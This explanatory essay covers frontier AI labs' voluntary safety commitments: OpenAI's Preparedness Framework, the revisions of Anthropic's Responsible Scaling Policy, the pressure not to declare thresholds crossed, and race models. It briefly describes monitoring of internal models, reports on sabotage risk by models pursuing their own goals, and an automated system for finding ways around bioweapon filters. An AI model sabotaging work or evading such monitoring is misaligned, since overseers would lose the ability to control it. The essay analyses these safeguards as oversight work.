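# Responsible conduct in AI research labs, and why self-restraint is hard to sustain as capabilities grow

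## What AI labs promise

A frontier lab is a company or research group that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. These labs spend enormous sums on computing power for training, which they recover largely by selling access to their models. But customers pay for abilities that other people can use to cause harm. A model that helps companies find flaws in their own software can also help criminals find flaws in other people's software, and a model that talks a student through laboratory work may also help someone make a weapon.

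Developers also cannot fully predict which abilities a new model will have. Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car might suddenly sprout a rocket booster. Since 2018 the labs have responded to such worries by publicly promising to test their models, hold some of them back and let outsiders check. Most of these are voluntary commitments, meaning safety promises that no law requires the labs to make. Laws have begun to cover some of the same subjects. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document on how its practices align with rules in California and the European Union, though it says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

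Self-restraint means forgoing something a lab could do and would profit from. Examples include delaying a finished product and giving scarce chips to safety research when the sales team could use them. Shelving a model because it works badly or because a regulator has forbidden it does not count. A lab that holds back a risky model is usually protecting its reputation as well as the public.

### The kinds of promise

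Researchers normally publish what they find, so the simplest form of restraint for a lab is to withhold publication. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but did not release the trained model. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that the decision might be wrong and that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway.

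In May of that year, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to "staged release", in which a lab publishes successively larger versions and studies the effects of each. It released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two bigger ones with partners in AI and security research. OpenAI recorded that the start-up Hugging Face and a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute also held back large models for a while. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months after first announcing it. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although one of its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Others had already released larger language models by that point, and OpenAI had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field one complete example of a staged release. OpenAI sold no product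 built on GPT-2 and gave up little money by waiting.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

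The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter may be the largest promise a company could make, but it is also very loose. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and the Charter has no procedure for deciding whether a rival is value-aligned or how near it has come. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. Its newer statement of principles, from April 2026, drops the idea of stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

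A conditional pause is a promise to stop training or release if a model reaches a set level of danger before the required safeguards are ready. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made the best-known such promise in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), dated 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely patterned on laboratory biosafety levels, and attached safety procedures to each level. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both whenever its ability to build bigger models outran its ability to follow the procedures. The company called this perhaps the most notable part of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies.

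When Anthropic announced the policy, it was unclear how much the pause would require, because the company had not yet written the measures for the fourth level. It promised only to write them before it reached the third, and conceded that they might require methods nobody had yet invented. Anthropic was honest about this, and the delay was probably unavoidable for systems nobody had built, but it meant that the company would later write the conditions that bound it. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite that February.

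Some labs have pledged staff or computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. To verify that share, an outsider would need to know the total and how the company counted. Vaguer pledges are even harder to verify. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives no amount. The company was more specific about monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), new checks on the internal activity of its most capable models add roughly 20% to the computing required, and OpenAI made them mandatory for certain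 training runs. An auditor with access could confirm that each of those runs uses the extra computing power.

Labs also promise to test their models, report the results and admit outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publish, for major deployments, what it tested, what it found and why it decided to release, though it reserves the right to redact. OpenAI will bring in outside evaluators if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". These promises are easier to keep than a promise to pause, and they matter mostly because without them nobody can tell whether a lab is keeping its harder promises.

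Governments have also obtained commitments from many companies at once. In July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the White House to test new models internally and externally before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They also promised to let third parties report vulnerabilities, to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, to publish their models' capabilities and limits, and to support research on social risks and uses of AI for public problems. None of the commitments specified when a company should withhold a model.

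In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, consulting governments and others as they saw fit.

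### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a lab's published document saying which abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. OpenAI's first was the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December. Version 2 followed in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised clearer guidance on how the company evaluates, governs and discloses. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again, but it made its decisions that summer under version 2, which is detailed enough to follow from beginning to end.

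A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its framework covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. A model reaches Critical in self-improvement if, for several months, it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. The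 Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the accounts of possible harm behind these thresholds.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, with certain scores set in advance as warning signs. It can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since an attacker might remove the refusals, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and also AI agents for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. The advisory group decides doubtful cases.

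**Finding.** The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The scores alone don't decide the finding, because the group also weighs how far to trust the tests. The answer can be uncertain, as it was for Astra, OpenAI's most capable model of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a firm finding that the model met the Critical threshold, the first finding at that level.

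**Required safeguards.** Safeguards are the protections a lab puts around a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring and security against theft. A High model needs security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it. For all three areas, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Staff describe the safeguards against malicious users and against harm the model causes on its own initiative in a Safeguards Report. The advisory group then judges whether these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

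Much depends on that phrase, but OpenAI attaches no probability to it and presents its long tables of safeguards as illustrations, without promising to apply any particular one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misbehaving models inside the company, but finds no stated level of assurance in the sections on safeguards and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems too harsh about the Critical threshold, where the instruction to halt is plain. The complaint is fair for High models, because two careful readers of the same Safeguards Report could disagree about whether OpenAI had met its own standard.

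Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision to release and can accept any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The group cannot block a decision by withholding its view. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. Outside experts may advise if the group asks, but they have no vote. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the executive whom the rules are meant to restrain also approves amendments to them, subject to the board's oversight.

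Version 2 has an escape clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already cause. Strict protections at one company prevent less harm if a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, and must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. These are serious conditions, and outsiders could at least see the announcement. But OpenAI does the confirming and judging itself, and the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree before the lower standard applies.

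### When a promise counts as kept

Most of these promises require little of a lab when it makes them. They become hard to keep when a valuable model is ready, the safeguards are not, and a competitor is about to release something similar. A lab that has never faced that situation has not broken its word, but its record is little evidence of what it would do. A lab has sustained a promise only if it kept it when that meant giving something up, such as sales, a lead over competitors, or computing power and staff time that would otherwise have gone into the next model.

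By this standard, GPT-2 was an easy case and the stop-and-assist clause remains untested. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to pause training and testing of its most capable models is a more serious candidate. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that in November the company cited the competitive disadvantage from that pause as a reason for common standards across the industry. A company arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals has some reason to stress this disadvantage, so its size needs evidence from other sources. It also matters whether OpenAI was keeping an earlier promise or making a new decision under pressure, since a lab can show real restraint without having kept any commitment.

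## How promises are rewritten and thresholds reinterpreted

A lab usually promises restraint long before it has to exercise it. This delay creates a problem that economists call time inconsistency, in which the plan that was best when it was made is no longer best when it has to be carried out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once people have built houses there, however, the government does better by protecting them than by letting them flood. Builders expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. Each of its choices is sensible at the time, but it ends up worse off than if it had been unable to go back on its announcement.

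Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why people can gain by removing their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and its enemy knows that. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) uses an example from Homer, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. For Elster, binding yourself means setting up an external constraint on your later choice, and a firm resolution does not count. A safety framework that a company can amend by itself barely meets that test, because the company can release itself whenever it likes, though it has to do so in public and may face consequences.

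### What a delay costs

A lab will keep a promise to delay a model if

cost of delay ≤ loss of reputation + expected penalty + value of the harm avoided.

The loss of reputation is what the lab would suffer for breaking its word. The expected penalty is the chance of a fine or lawsuit multiplied by its size, and is usually close to zero for a voluntary commitment. The last term is the value the lab places on avoiding the harm, which may be much less than the harm to everyone else.

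Suppose keeping a promise means a six-week delay that costs a lab 10% of its revenue for those weeks. If the lab earns $1 billion a year, the delay costs about $11.5 million. If it earns $65 billion a year, keeping the same promise costs 65 times as much, about $750 million.

The 10% is an assumption, and the true share could be much higher for a lab whose customers want the newest model. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The company has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however its business does.

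The reasons to keep a promise can also grow, because a larger company has more reputation to lose and more capable models can do more harm. But nothing ensures that these reasons grow as fast as revenue, and a lab that thinks a rival is about to release something equally dangerous will put little value on the harm it avoids by keeping its promise.

A lab that finds a promise too burdensome rarely has to break it openly. It can rewrite the promise before it takes effect, which should damage its reputation less than a plain breach. Or it can conclude that its model has not reached the threshold that triggers the promise. Anthropic's RSP is a good place to study both, because the company publishes the old versions along with its reasons for changing them. That openness also makes Anthropic's retreats easier to find than those of labs that promised or explained less.

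### From version 1.0 to version 3.3

In 2023, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised a conditional pause with a very narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, traces how that exception widened. Anthropic originally said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with the defence.

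Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a much broader escape clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, and this put the world at serious risk. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor. To lower its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI adopted a similar clause about rivals six months later.

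Anthropic also used version 2.0 to relax rules it had just failed to meet. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish a required safety buffer, which was meant to ensure that a model scaled up sixfold would still fall short of the threshold. It amended the policy to note that current methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and its reasons were sensible, since rushed tests are often poor. But when a company misses its own deadline and then extends it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the old rule was mistaken or the company just found it inconvenient.

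Some revisions made the policy more demanding. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems improve.

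Six weeks later, in version 2.2, Anthropic changed a footnote listing the kinds of thief that security at ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, did not have to stop. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled people with inside access whom a government had recruited or coerced. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, but skilled people who already have access are among the hardest thieves to stop, and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and later led the rewriting of the policy, has said that staff disagreed about what the standard covered. In his view, protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights was never realistic in the time available. If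 so, the change brought the policy into line with what Anthropic could do, just before the ASL-3 requirements took effect.

The comprehensive rewrite, Version 3.0, came on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table lists the changes that matter most for restraint.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
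|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic makes no promise to pause, but publishes its view of the risk and its reasons for going ahead |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strong future safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from a lower level and adds more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| States try to steal model weights | Anthropic must be able to resist them at higher capability levels | Anthropic recommends this protection for the whole industry |
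| Models speed up AI research | Two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | One threshold: two years of progress in one |

The second row may be the most important. Williams and Freund point out that the escape clause had already made every commitment conditional in principle. But a company that wanted to use it had to come forward and justify lowering its standards, whereas Anthropic now needs no justification for staying where it is.

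The commitments Anthropic still makes unilaterally are modest. It will keep at least its ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. If a model could carry out high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. It will also make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

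Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company will grade itself on, though Anthropic says they are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

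Three small revisions followed. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic explained that the AI research threshold referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, because some readers had taken it to mean researchers' productivity. It also stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. This had always been true, and it is much weaker than a promise to pause. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside review of Risk Reports. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Its next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to both thresholds since the previous report.

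### Why costly thresholds go undeclared

On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a single one that had been Anthropic's working definition of AI R&D-5, so a model now had to be more capable to reach the policy's next threshold.

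Anthropic had been planning the change for a long time, although the timing looks bad. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints an account by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who wrote that staff had been able to read early discussion of a similar approach since January 2025 and had seen drafts for at least three months before publication. Anthropic also gained little by deciding that Opus 4.6 fell short of AI R&D-4, because a different finding would not have stopped its work. AI R&D-4 required an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had identified the main dangers from a model pursuing goals of its own and had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 along with the finding.

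When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it expected tests to show fairly clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it encountered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions about biology. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends, the company has a more powerful model.

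When the evidence is ambiguous, the consequences of declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can influence the judgement of whether it has. Suppose a lab thinks it equally likely that a model has or has not crossed a threshold that requires a pause. If the lab declares that the model has crossed it, the lab has to pause. If it declares that the model has not, it faces consequences only if somebody later shows that the call was wrong, which hardly anyone could do with evidence this unclear. So the more disruptive the required response, the more proof people will want before they declare the threshold crossed. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff can commission another study or put more weight on the capability tests the model failed, and each step is easy to defend.

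Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic. The thresholds that worried him were AI R&D-5 and the higher one for weapons, which staff generally understood to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing development almost as much. He says there was therefore enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he was under that pressure himself, so he is not the best judge of its effects.

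In May 2025, by comparison, Anthropic could not determine whether its latest models gave meaningful help with biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, as a precaution, and later described their cost to the company as reasonable. This is what the condition about costs would lead us to expect when safeguards are affordable, though one case cannot prove the rule.

### The argument over version 3.0

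Karnofsky, who helped devise this type of policy in 2023, thinks thresholds drove useful work when the required safeguards were difficult but achievable. Anthropic made its filters for chemical and biological weapons hard to trick partly because the policy required it, and he doubts that so many departments would otherwise have cooperated. But the requirements at the higher levels seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or keep making ordinary improvements and hope they would not need to comply soon.

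Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic would achieve little by pausing alone. In his view, some rivals would see an opportunity, and governments would probably treat the pause as a false alarm because the evidence of danger was so unclear. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument to TIME, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. Kaplan said it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company had made a U-turn. Anthropic had hoped governments would be helping to enforce the most demanding safeguards by the time models needed them. It now says policymakers have turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

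These arguments are serious, even though both men work for the company that the change frees from a constraint. The arguments mostly concern whether the new policy is better than the old one. Many critics agree that it is, but object on other grounds.

Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he says that it still broke them and that people had relied on them when deciding whether to support the company. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggests that Anthropic benefited from the impression that the policy was binding when it answered critics, recruited people who cared about safety, and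 argued for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted stricter rules.

Much of the dispute concerns an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered an online complaint that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the pause wording. He now says that he was only describing the conditions and never claimed that Anthropic couldn't change them. That may be a fair account of one comment, but a reader who saw the words "we commit to pause" in 2023 would hardly have guessed that the company might withdraw them as the difficult levels approached. Thomas defends Hubinger's comment and prefers version 3.0, but he agrees that many employees, himself included, showed poor judgement in making the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were.

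Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs, said he had never trusted the policy. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something expensive for safety later had backed out "as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who turned down higher offers and sold his company to Google on the understanding that it would have an ethics board. Yudkowsky's generalisation is too sweeping. Anthropic promised ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, had to build new filters to provide them, and activated them in 2025, though with the narrower security standard. His claim is much harder to rebut for promises that would have made a lab lose its position among the leaders.

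Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the new transparency but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment prompts anyone to act. A pause would have been such a moment. Williams and Freund similarly expect that if Anthropic published a Risk Report concluding that the risk was unacceptably high and then released the model anyway, this would attract much less attention than a pause.

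Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They like the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models, and note that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also worry that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything in return. And they argue that if Anthropic really believes no lab can act safely alone, it should campaign harder for regulation. Their verdict depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next, which is reasonable but leaves open whether the company should have dropped the promise.

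### Is an honest revision better than an empty promise?

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow.

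This argument is convincing if the promise was certain to fail. A false promise misleads employees, investors and governments, who might have made other plans. Karnofsky adds that changing the promise at the last possible moment would have set a worse example for other labs than changing it earlier on principle.

But a promise also affects what a lab will do, because breaking it is costly. In the condition above, suppose, again only for illustration, that breaking the promise would cost a lab $400 million in reputation, that the lab expects no legal penalty, and that it values the harm avoided at $300 million. With the promise in place, the lab will accept any delay that costs up to $700 million. Without it, the lab will accept a delay only up to $300 million. A delay costing $750 million will not happen in either case, so there the honest lab just tells people the truth sooner. A delay costing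 $500 million will happen only if the promise is in place.

Whether dropping the promise was justified therefore depends on how many real cases lie in that middle range. Karnofsky is probably right that no frontier lab would have gone through with a pause lasting years. A delay of a few weeks while staff finish a safeguard is more plausible, but Anthropic gave up its promise for both. It could have kept a narrower promise, such as waiting up to a stated number of weeks. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that Anthropic could have met, including minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

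An open revision also weakens later promises. People who have watched a company withdraw one commitment will expect less of the next, so the company loses less reputation by withdrawing that one too. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's policy as a statent of intent, and has pledged to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever makes a long and costly pause. The argument was still going in the autumn, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of choices that had required some sacrifice. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that they included aggressive filters on biology and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Those choices are evidence that a lab can restrain itself without a binding promise, but nobody can tell from them which sacrifices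 it will accept next time.

Anthropic has met at least one of its non-binding goals. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report such flaws. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it built an automated system and met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic made the comparison itself. The goal was a research project that did not require holding back a product, and nobody can yet say whether Anthropic would keep to a Roadmap goal that conflicted with a launch date.

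### The new threshold is reached

A harder test of version 3.0 came in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its new threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says is not close. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend, if it continues, is likely to produce even greater acceleration.

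In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The unpublished version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR had access to the private report and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The estimate was so close to the threshold that honest people could have disagreed about whether the models had crossed it, though Zinner notes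 that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study of Anthropic's progress. Using a combined score from many benchmarks, it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, a range that extends well below and well above the threshold. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

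Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its prospectus shows how its position changed. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In an assessment dated a day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the 10 November statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

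This is partly what Karnofsky predicted. With no pause attached to the threshold, Anthropic declared it based on a forecast, without waiting for proof that would have arrived late. But the lack of a pause may not be the main reason. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal claims. Anthropic had also been less candid in public than in private in August, when no pause was at stake. Commercial secrecy may explain some of that. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's extensive redactions of METR's study by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

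The declaration also lets us compare what the old and new policies would have required. The threshold closely resembles the old AI R&D-5, which Karnofsky expected to force a long pause unless Anthropic could protect its models from state-backed thieves. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically check whether its models' goals match its intentions. These measures may be useful, but none of them obliges the company to pause. Karnofsky could fairly reply that if crossing the threshold had still meant pausing, Anthropic might still have been looking for reasons to say it had not crossed it.

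Later that month Anthropic did choose to slow down, announcing a six-week delay in developing new models, as Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reported. It had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier.

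## How competition between labs weakens restraint

Jared Kaplan said Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because competitors were "blazing ahead". A lab that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the public is hardly any safer. Researchers were building mathematical models of this problem before OpenAI existed. In some, the labs race to disaster however much they have to lose, while in others they slow down voluntarily. Much depends on what the labs can see of each other's work and whether they can respond.

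### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of working as intended and a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

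A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", the loss it feels from the rival's win. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* minus the lead. That number is also the follower's chance of success, so it is roughly what the follower gains by overtaking. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − enmity). It will therefore stay behind as long as

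*s* − lead ≤ *s* × (1 − enmity),

which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead ÷ enmity. So the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. The follower could then overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. It gets the same payoff by staying behind, since half of 0.6 is also 0.3. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution. The follower never wins in this example, but the leader takes more risk the closer the follower is.

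Armstrong and colleagues then vary the number of teams and what they know, drawing each team's capability at random from a range. The wider the range, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, and the lower the risk. With a range from 0 to 1 and enmity of 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If every team knows everyone's capability, the chances rise to 67% and 83%. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to cut corners, and it can't use that knowledge to reach a better agreement with the others.

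More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is that extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first success determines the whole outcome, that teams choose their level of safety only once, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Frontier labs, by contrast, release new models every few months, can make money from second place, and can respond to each other's moves. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic version could let the race unfold over time, and several economists have since built one.

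### When rivals can respond

In the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. If a rival will deploy anyway and the damage falls on both sides, a player that waits suffers the same harm and also comes second. This result depends on the belief that the rival will go ahead.

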